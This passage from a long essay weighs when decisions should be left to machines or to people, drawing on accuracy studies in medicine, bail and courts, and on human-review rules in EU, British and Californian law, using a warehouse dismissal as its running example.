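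*The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (Schneier, 2025) distinguishes decisions based on facts from decisions based on judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so we should want the most accurate tool. Immigration policy is a matter of values, with no single right answer. Schneier imagines that people will work out the rules and machines may then apply them, sending the hard cases back to people.

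Schneier's and Robbins's lines agree about the tumour and about immigration policy, but they can differ when a machine applies a rule that people have already made. Schneier might let software apply a rule against dismissing "conscientious" workers, while Robbins would presumably object that calling someone conscientious is an evaluation. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) also allows machines to carry out moral decisions that people made in advance, but it rules out any autonomous behaviour that influences the decision's outcome. This is very strict, because software that has to work out whether someone is a soldier or a civilian would already be influencing the outcome.

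Neither line depends on how much is at stake. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices?* explicitly rejects that test and the idea that people should keep all personal decisions. It relies on the philosopher Ruth Chang's distinction between normative questions, such as which career would be best for me, and non-normative ones, such as which share will give me the best return.

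Most supervised jobs mix the two kinds of question:

| Decision | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | Is the tumour cancerous? | Are some extra months worth the side effects to this patient? |
| Parole | How likely is this prisoner to reoffend? | How much risk justifies keeping someone in prison? |
| Loan | How likely is this applicant to repay? | How many reliable borrowers may a bank turn away to avoid losses? |
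| Dismissal | How far did output fall, and was the worker ill? | Should output lost to illness count? |

Giving the middle column to software and the right-hand column to people works only if the software's output stays in the middle column. "A 30% chance of reoffending" stays there, but "high risk" doesn't, because someone has already decided how much risk is high. The tumour example also involves a value judgement. Scans are often ambiguous, and how suspicious one must be before the software flags it depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to frighten a healthy patient. Johnson's objection to Moor applies here too, since choosing what to measure is partly a choice about what matters.

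The lines separate questions better than they separate jobs. An employer can still apply them by having the software report measurements and having named people set the thresholds. Schneier's plan to send hard cases back to people is less reliable because the software has to recognise those cases, which the original warehouse system could not do.

Knowing how accurate a machine is doesn't settle whether to use it. One reader of Schneier's essay pointed out that self-driving cars might kill fewer people than human drivers do, but a society could still find the deaths they cause less acceptable.

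### What people say they want

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) reports a survey about 100 tasks taken from research papers, popular media and everyday life. People rarely wanted AI to have full control and strongly preferred that a person lead and the machine help. Their trust in the machine was most closely related to how much they would delegate.

Not all results show a preference for human decisions. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI, though this may reflect their opinion of politicians more than their opinion of AI. The Americans in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to human ones when they didn't know who had written them. Rating a paragraph differs from being judged by its author, but some of the preference for human decisions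 may be a reaction to the "AI" label.

Even a clear preference for human deciders can be a mistake. *Robophobia* argues that our bias against non-human deciders is bad for us, for example if we reject self-driving cars because of a single fatal accident. The city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes in 2018, under pressure from residents. According to Huq, the human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. But people can also have good reasons for a preference that looks like bias, at least when the decision is about a person rather than a water pipe. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that advocates of replacing flawed human decision-makers with machines fail to account for them.

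Preferences also change. Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising to us may seem ordinary to our children, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* says that people may in time call for government decisions by AI. A case for human decisions based only on their popularity would fail if opinion shifted. Susienka's argument would still hold, because a defendant's claim to recognition doesn't depend on how many other people want the same thing.

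A person's preference carries the most weight when it concerns their own case. If a patient wants to hear a diagnosis from a doctor, the hospital has a reason to send one, even if the patient can't show that doctors are more accurate. Another patient may prefer to read the diagnosis alone on a screen. A majority's opinion about how these patients ought to feel carries much less weight than either patient's own preference.

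## The case for letting machines decide

The case for letting machines decide is mostly about patients who would get the wrong treatment because a hospital had a doctor make the diagnosis when software is wrong less often. The hospital loses little by having a doctor deliver the software's diagnosis to patients who want that.

Suppose a benefits agency settles 100,000 claims a year. Its officials get tired, have prejudices and disagree with each other about similar claims, and they decide 6% of cases wrongly. Software would decide 4% wrongly. These invented figures show how the mistakes might overlap:

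| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official right | 93,000 | 1,000 |
| Official wrong | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The agency makes 2,000 more wrong decisions a year by keeping its officials than it would by using software. Software also makes mistakes, but that doesn't justify keeping the officials, because they make more. Dignity and legitimacy may still count in the officials' favour, but then the agency has to tell 3,000 people that it got their cases wrong for the sake of those values.

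The 1,000 people whom only the software gets wrong could complain too. The usual answer is that nobody knows in advance who they will be, and that switching to software cuts every claimant's risk from 6% to 4%. That is a good answer if every claimant faces the average risk.

### Bias and noise

Human judgement goes wrong in two ways. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and noise is unwanted variation between people who judge the same case. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 24 months, and five judges who read the same file choose 18, 24, 30, 36 and 42 months. Their average is 30, so as a group they are biased by 6 months towards severity. The spread around that average is the noise, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 months. If we square each judge's error, so that large mistakes count for more, the two parts add up exactly:

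average squared error = bias² + noise²

108 = 36 + 72

Two-thirds of the error here is noise. A program that always chose 30 months would be as biased as the judges, but its squared error would be only 36. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a program that always chose 36 months would have a squared error of 144, which is higher than the judges'.

Noise is hard to notice in a single case. An offender sentenced to 42 months, for example, never finds out that another judge in the same courthouse would have given 18.

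A fixed scoring formula has no noise of this kind, because the same facts always produce the same score. But in Libert and colleagues' simulated jobs, many language models gave opposite decisions on the same prompt.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons of clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts and forms a judgement, and statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them. The formula did at least as well as the expert in nearly every comparison. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues looked at 136 comparisons and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, with experts clearly ahead in only a few.

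Inconsistency in human judgment explains part of this. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to clinicians' diagnoses, and most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Each formula applied its clinician's approach the same way every time.

Meehl also described when to ignore a formula. A formula may reliably predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should expect him to stay at home. The illness in the warehouse case is the same kind of exception. However, experts may wrongly think they have found such an exception and overrule a formula that was right.

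Bail decisions gave researchers a large modern test of human and machine prediction, because judges must predict what defendants will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City cases. In their simulations, its predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here covers failing to return to court. More recently, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported. Systematic mistakes are bias rather than noise, so averaging several of these judges' predictions might not remove them.

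### Why not keep both?

An organisation could show the machine's answer to a person and let the person decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

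The average hides a split. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI alone beat people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
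| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. With the hotel reviews, giving a person the final say led to 40 fewer correct answers in every 1,000 than letting the machine decide alone.

This is strong evidence against having the AI advise on every case while a person decides, which is how more than 95% of the systems in the analysis worked. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their results were slightly positive, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive. The comparison also depends on knowing whether the person or the AI does better alone, and an organisation that hasn't measured this could easily drop the wrong one.

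In the JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors draw the boldest conclusion from this research. They argue that AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctors using AI at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to grow as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose their skills. The same happened in chess, where AI alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers by 2017, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

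Two of the four have money at stake. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in it and in OpenAI. That is a reason to check their evidence, some of which is weaker than it sounds. In one comparison they cite, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians worked without help from colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A better example is a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

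The American Medical Association disagrees with the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people wouldn't, but their preference doesn't show whether a doctor or a model would treat them better.

### Mammograms

The best recent evidence from ordinary medical work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts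 interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last difference, about 12%, could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a substantial increase in these cancers, as it was designed to do.

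This trial offers only limited support for handing decisions over to AI, because a radiologist read every scan. It shows that radiologists working with AI can do better than radiologists without it. The AI decided how many radiologists would read each scan, but the trial did not test having the AI read scans alone.

A Spanish trial went further by letting AI label 19,917 of 31,301 examinations as normal without any human review, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Two radiologists, helped by AI, read each of the rest. The Institut national du cancer (2026) reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations. However, 14.8% more women were called back for further tests, or about seven more per 1,000. The trial's results can't settle whether finding one more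 cancer is worth seven more recalls, because that depends on values.

In this trial the machine made the decisions itself, but only in cases it rated as low-risk. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that even Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they think people and AI currently work best together.

### Language models as doctors and judges

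Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 models with hundreds of physicians in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024; published in *Science* in 2026). The most realistic test used the records of 79 emergency patients in Boston. Given only what staff knew when the patient arrived, o1 named the right diagnosis or something very close in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two experienced physicians. Two other physicians graded the answers and mostly couldn't tell which were o1's.

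The gap between o1 and the better physician is nine patients, so chance may account for a good part of it. The gap shrank to three patients at admission, when more information was available. Brodeur and colleagues overstate their results when they describe "superhuman" performance in every experiment. In one set of diagnostic cases, for instance, the model's lead over physicians was not statistically significant. But o1 dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

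Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model's task was to give a second opinion, not to manage patients in real time. Brodeur and colleagues say much the same. Emergency doctors often have to decide whom to treat first and who can go home, and they may do that well without knowing the exact diagnosis.

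In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. In a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply, AI models followed the rules consistently and without mistakes, while judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

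GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the human judges did, but Posner doubts that this makes it a better judge. Law students also decided the appeal much as GPT-4o did, and in a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked whether anyone would want students to be judges. He thinks experienced judges respond to things that written opinions leave out, and that a model trained on those opinions learns only the "official story". He may be right, but a judge's sympathy can also get a likeable defendant a better result than an equally guilty one. We can't say who judged better in the experiment without first deciding whether sympathy is wisdom or bias.

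Courts can also gain from AI without giving up any decisions. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly gave some of 1,559 Pakistani trial judges an AI assistant, with or without training in how to use it. The judges used it mainly to clarify the law and help with drafting. With training and typical exposure, districts resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. A court that wants shorter queues may therefore not need to replace its judges.

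### From accuracy to authority

AI can improve performance on a measured task without improving the outcome that matters. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and more than 9,000 patients in Kenya. Clinicians with an AI assistant were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians had no assistant, and the difference was not significant even after adjustment for clinic and clinician. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, Ranji uses this trial to argue that doing better on measurable steps is not the same as giving better care.

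Emanuel's side could also read the trial as a sign that the AI might have done better alone. Experts reviewed the AI's advice in 1,000 cases where it had raised a serious alert, and judged about 92% of it at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the experts thought 71.6% of the clinicians' responses were unjustified. But the trial didn't test the AI alone, and experts also preferred the assisted clinicians' treatment plans, even though those plans made no detectable difference to patients.

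Past human decisions can also distort measurements of how well an algorithm decides. Bail records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by relying on the more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose later conduct they know, and let the algorithm pick ten more to jail. If 9 of the remaining 80 fail to return to court, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better at the same rate of jailing. Researchers can't use this method to learn what would happen if courts released people whom even lenient judges jail.

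The problem is worse when people's opinions are the only measure. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading language models scored higher than practising physicians on 60 cases scored by five senior practitioners. A high score therefore shows that a model recommends what senior practitioners would approve of, and a remedy that doesn't work would still earn points if they approved of it.

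Switching to software may also change who is affected by errors. Suppose that 5,000 of the benefits agency's claimants have irregular earnings, and that officials get 6% of these cases wrong while the software gets 16% wrong. The software's overall error rate can still be 4%, because it does better with everyone else. But the argument that switching reduces everyone's risk fails for claimants with irregular earnings, whose risk has nearly tripled. The agency could keep officials for this group if it has identified the group. Equalising every measure of error across groups is usually impossible, but an organisation can at least check that no group does much worse than before. The Swedish trial checked this and found that the improvement held across ages and breast densities. In the bail simulations, the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities.

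Finally, one system can repeat the same mistake in every case. Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same software and it reads the same application, the chance is 20%, even though the average number of wrongful rejections is the same. Inconsistency among human recruiters is wasteful, but it gives people a second chance. Engineers who find a mistake in a single system can correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder with 500 recruiters, but the value of this advantage depends on whether anyone is looking for the mistake.

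### When the argument succeeds

The argument from accuracy is convincing if all of these conditions hold:

- People agree on what counts as a wrong decision, and wrong decisions come to light, including those in rejected cases.
- The machine alone has done better than both the current staff and the staff with the machine's help, on real cases from the same job.
- No identifiable group ends up much worse off, or people keep deciding that group's cases.
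- Someone keeps looking for repeated mistakes, and the people affected can get a mistake corrected.
- Whoever has the right to make the decision has chosen to hand it over and can take it back.

The last condition is needed because accuracy doesn't give anyone a right to decide. It is easiest to meet when the people affected agree to the arrangement. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for settling disputes, and two companies that choose a quick, cheap ruling from a machine have much less reason to complain than a defendant who had no choice.

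Adjusting insulin doses comes close to meeting the conditions, because the patient's blood sugar soon shows whether a dose was wrong. Clearing low-risk mammograms may meet them too, if follow-up confirms that few cancers are missed and people accept the extra recalls. In both examples, the machine takes over a narrow kind of case and doctors keep the rest of the job.

Bail decisions meet these conditions only in part. An algorithm may predict more accurately than a judge whether a defendant will return to court, but people still have to decide how much risk justifies jailing someone. Sentencing fails the first condition because no later event shows which sentence was right.

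Dismissal fails it too, at least in the warehouse. If the company dismisses the worker who was ill, it will never learn how much that worker would have produced after recovering. Its records will cover only the workers who stayed, so the software may look more accurate than it is.

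## Decisions the law reserves for people

Dismissal software may be hard to justify, but that doesn't make it illegal. What a manager has to do before the worker gets the letter depends on where the warehouse is. California, the European Union and Britain keep people involved in four ways, often using more than one at once:

| Technique | Main example | When a person has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on solely automated decisions | Article 22 of the EU's data protection law | Before the decision |
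| Duty to check the software's output | California's SB 947 | Before the employer acts on the output |
| Right to human intervention | Articles 22A to 22D of Britain's data protection law | After the decision, if the person affected asks |
| Duty to design systems for oversight | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | While the system is in use |

American bills describe the human role in decisions in different ways. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* lists bills that call for "oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review" or a human "final" decision-maker. These terms can leave it unclear whether a person makes the decision from the start or only hears appeals.

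### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Losing a job clearly qualifies. The software doesn't have to involve AI, so the article covers decisions made by even a system that only counts items.

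The ban in Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person still has the right to ask for someone to intervene afterwards, to give their side and to contest the decision.

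Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 was a ban or only a right that people had to invoke. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that it is a ban. The court also held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, which stops two firms from escaping the ban by dividing one decision between them. In 2025, the court considered the case of a customer who couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

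When drivers challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud, the company said that its risk team had reviewed the cases. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court disagreed in 2023 because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. European regulators had taken a similar view in their 2018 guidelines, under which a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

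This is a sensible reading of "solely", but it means that if a company's reviewer does just enough for a decision not to count as solely automated, the person affected loses both the protection of the ban and the right to human intervention. A warehouse manager who reads each file briefly and rejects one recommendation in fifty might be doing enough. A dismissed worker would have to find out how the manager reviewed the files and then persuade a court that the review was a formality, which took the Uber drivers about two and a half years.

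In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Under the proposed wording, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Regulators have read "necessary" much more strictly, so the change would make the contract exception considerably easier to use.

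### Britain's move to review on request

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". An organisation may now generally make such decisions, even important ones, if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

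Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, discusses hiring software in *Meaningful human involvement*. The rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person makes the final decision about every candidate, including the low scorers. Helping to design or configure the scoring model is not enough. If a recruiter reads only the top twenty of five hundred ranked applications, the other 480 applicants have had an automated decision and can ask for a person to look at it.

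Article 22B keeps a much stricter rule for sensitive information, including health data. A significant decision based on such data needs meaningful human involvement unless the person explicitly consents, or a contract or law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. In the warehouse, the original system ignores sickness, so the company could let it dismiss people and offer a review afterwards. Oddly, if the company improved the system by adding sickness records, a person would probably have to make the decision. The company could comply by having a manager decide whenever a worker has been ill, which would also be a good way to avoid the wrongful dismissal.

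Unlike a check beforehand, the right to intervention afterwards lets the worker supply the missing fact. A worker who says "I was in hospital" gives the reviewer better evidence than another look at the output figures would. But the worker has already lost the job by then, and has to know about the right and use it. A nominal reviewer could also confirm the decision without seriously considering the new information. Ordinary employment law may help more, since a British employer that dismisses someone for poor performance without hearing their side risks losing an unfair dismissal claim, provided the worker has been there long enough to bring one.

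In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described British law on AI as "patchy and confused". It had heard evidence of AI systems flagging workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee warned that having a person in the loop is not enough. According to Crick, it also thought a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

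The committee's standard is demanding, because people in hiring experiments moved towards the recommendations they saw, even when some of them thought the recommendations poor. To meet it reliably, an organisation might have to make reviewers record their own view before they see the software's recommendation. The committee also objected that AI developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their products, which are often less able to prevent harm. It asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator, and gave the government two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

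### From SB 7 to SB 947

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have made employers tell workers in advance about automated decision systems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even harmless tools. He also opposed a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input, because ratings could help employers reward good staff. According to HR Dive, he expected forthcoming privacy regulations to deal with other parts of the bill.

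Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, then introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, which did not require advance notice or any notice to job applicants. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it. The coalition argued that the bill covered low-risk uses and businesses of every size, that compliance would be expensive, and that small employers would face costly lawsuits over any misstep. It also thought the bill would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias.

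Some of these objections became weaker as the bill changed. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) describes the 4 June version, which was much stronger than the one Newsom signed on 30 September. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) contains the enacted text.

| | Version of 4 June 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
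| What the reviewer must do if the employer relies primarily on the system | Conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, using the system's own data or other relevant information |
| What the worker can get on request | A copy of the last 12 months of their data that the system primarily used | A "meaningful, objective description" of their data that the system used |
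| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned if the employer intends to use the prediction in employment decisions | No general ban |
| Can a worker sue under the law? | Yes | No, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) |

The coalition's warning about lawsuits was stronger in early June, when the bill would still have let workers sue. The change to the reviewer's job matters more for the quality of decisions, because an independent investigation would have required the reviewer to gather information.

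### What "solely" and "primarily" trigger

From 1 July 2027, an employer in California may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses, or may rely on the data behind the output alone. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision.

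An employer that relied primarily on the system must also give the employee a separate written notice, in plain language, when it announces the decision. The notice has to include four things:

- that the employer relied primarily on an automated system
- that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output
- how to contact someone for more information, and the employee's right to a description of their own data
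- that the employer may not retaliate against the employee for using these rights

The law doesn't define "solely" or "primarily". Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* had already pointed out that SB 7 gave no clear guidance on how to tell the two apart. The line between "primarily" and anything less may cause more trouble, because an employer that decides the software was only one factor among several doesn't have to appoint a reviewer or send a notice. The employee may then never learn that software was used.

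Under the law, once someone enforcing it shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Without this provision, the employee's side would have to prove what a manager was thinking. But someone still has to report the case, and the state's labour commissioner or a public prosecutor has to take it up.

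### The warehouse dismissal in California

If a company's warehouse software sends a dismissal letter itself, the company is relying solely on the software, which breaks the law. If a manager signs the letter because the software recommended dismissal, the company is relying primarily on the software, so someone has to corroborate the decision.

The corroboration could take about a minute. The output data confirms that the worker missed the target for several weeks. On a literal reading, the law allows the reviewer to rely on "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output", so the dismissal can go ahead. The company can truthfully tell the worker that a person reviewed and corroborated the dismissal.

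A labour commissioner could argue for a stricter reading, because the law requires the reviewer to corroborate the decision as well as the figures. Accurate figures can show that output fell, but not that dismissal is the right response. An output that omits the illness is also arguably incomplete, so a reviewer who knew about the illness should reject the recommendation. But the law doesn't require the reviewer to look for missing facts or ask the worker. Even the June version, with its independent investigation, did not expressly require the investigator to talk to the worker, though an honest investigator would probably have done so.

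The notice gives the worker someone to call, but the company doesn't have to reconsider its decision. Other laws may protect the worker, such as California's civil rights law if the illness amounts to a disability. SB 947 also forbids employers to use automated systems to violate such laws.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A company that broke the law once in each of 40 dismissals would owe $20,000, a small sum for a large employer. A court action could cost more, because the commissioner or a prosecutor may also seek punitive damages and legal fees.

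A ban on solely automated dismissal might not cover even the kind of case that the Assembly's labour committee cites. A system dismissed a software developer in California because of an error in its data, and locked him out of the office and his workstation without anyone intervening. He lost three weeks' pay before his employer sorted it out. The enacted definition of an automated decision system excludes "identity and access management tools" and requires a process derived from AI, machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics. An employer whose ordinary office software malfunctioned like this could therefore argue that the law didn't apply.

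California's privacy regulations describe a human reviewer better than SB 947 does. They require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. SB 947 leaves these rules in place for the businesses they cover, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes SB 947's duties as additions to existing regulations.

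Oregon's guidance for AI use in state government, *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), has the same weakness as SB 947. It tells reviewers to scan an output and verify facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and conclusions. For repetitive work such as reading scanned documents, checking a sample may be enough. That is reasonable for transcription, where the right answer is on the page. But a reviewer who checked the warehouse file this way would find every number correct.

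### Designing a system that people can oversee

The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that build high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires them to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
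- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Article 26 in turn requires employers and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate workers or help decide whom to dismiss, and many systems for hiring, credit, public benefits and policing.

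This technique comes closest to fixing what went wrong in the warehouse. The software company knew that the system had no sickness records, but the manager didn't. A supplier that has to make its product's limitations understandable would have good reason to state this one on the screen next to every recommendation. The other three techniques don't require suppliers to make limitations understandable. The Act might not cover the warehouse system, though, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people, and comparing a count with a fixed target is a very simple rule of that kind.

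Article 14 requires the supplier to make oversight possible, not to ensure that it happens. A system with clear warnings and a stop button would still comply if the manager accepted every recommendation without checking it. The employer might then be in breach of Article 26, but would look compliant on paper if the manager had a training certificate and formal authority. An inspector would have to examine how the manager worked, for example by testing whether they caught planted errors.

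The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule makes it harder to approve a match without really checking it, but two people who both see the system's answer first may well make the same mistake.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as employment and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Until December 2027, an EU worker dismissed by software has to rely mainly on Article 22 and employment law.

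### Medical and insurance decisions

Some medical rules require a person only for refusals. Under a California law in force since January 2025, a health insurer may deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or another qualified health professional makes the decision. That professional must be competent in the specific clinical issue and consider the patient's history and circumstances. Software may still approve a request without a professional's involvement.

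This arrangement directs human review to the decisions where a mistake would harm the patient most, and it specifies who the reviewer is and what they must consider. A reviewer can still sign a refusal without considering the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, even a well-qualified doctor could not have considered a patient's history in that time. A rule like California's gives a regulator grounds to object, but only if the regulator asks for the timing data.

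According to CalChamber (2026), California's AB 1979 would have banned AI tools in health care. The Chamber dropped its opposition in July 2026, after amendments relaxed the bill's oversight requirements and replaced its liability provisions. In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance, so Article 14 will apply to them from December 2027.

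### Weapons

The United States has a narrow rule for nuclear weapons. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), White House policy prohibits agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a president who personally makes the final decision could still start a war by mistake after receiving a false warning of an attack.

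No comparable international rule covers autonomous weapons in general. Governments have discussed such a rule at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

Anyone who drafts such a rule will face the same problem as California's legislators, except that the reviewer will have less time and mistakes can't be reversed. An operator who approved every target within seconds would satisfy a rule that only required a person in the loop. A stronger rule would have to specify what the operator must know about the target and how much time they must be given to refuse.

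## When the supervisor is a machine

A machine supervisor monitors, evaluates or directs the work of people or of other AI systems. Laws on automated decisions mostly put a person in charge of checking a machine, but in many warehouses software checks the people. The main worry when a machine supervises people is the power it gives their employer. Machines usually supervise other AI because there is too much output for anyone to read, and the main worry then is that the supervisor will miss the same errors as the system it checks.

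### Software that manages people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job, such as allocating shifts, setting targets and rating performance. One detailed account of it comes from a letter that a lawyer for Amazon sent to the US National Labor Relations Board in September 2018, after a warehouse worker complained about his dismissal. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* describes the process in the letter:

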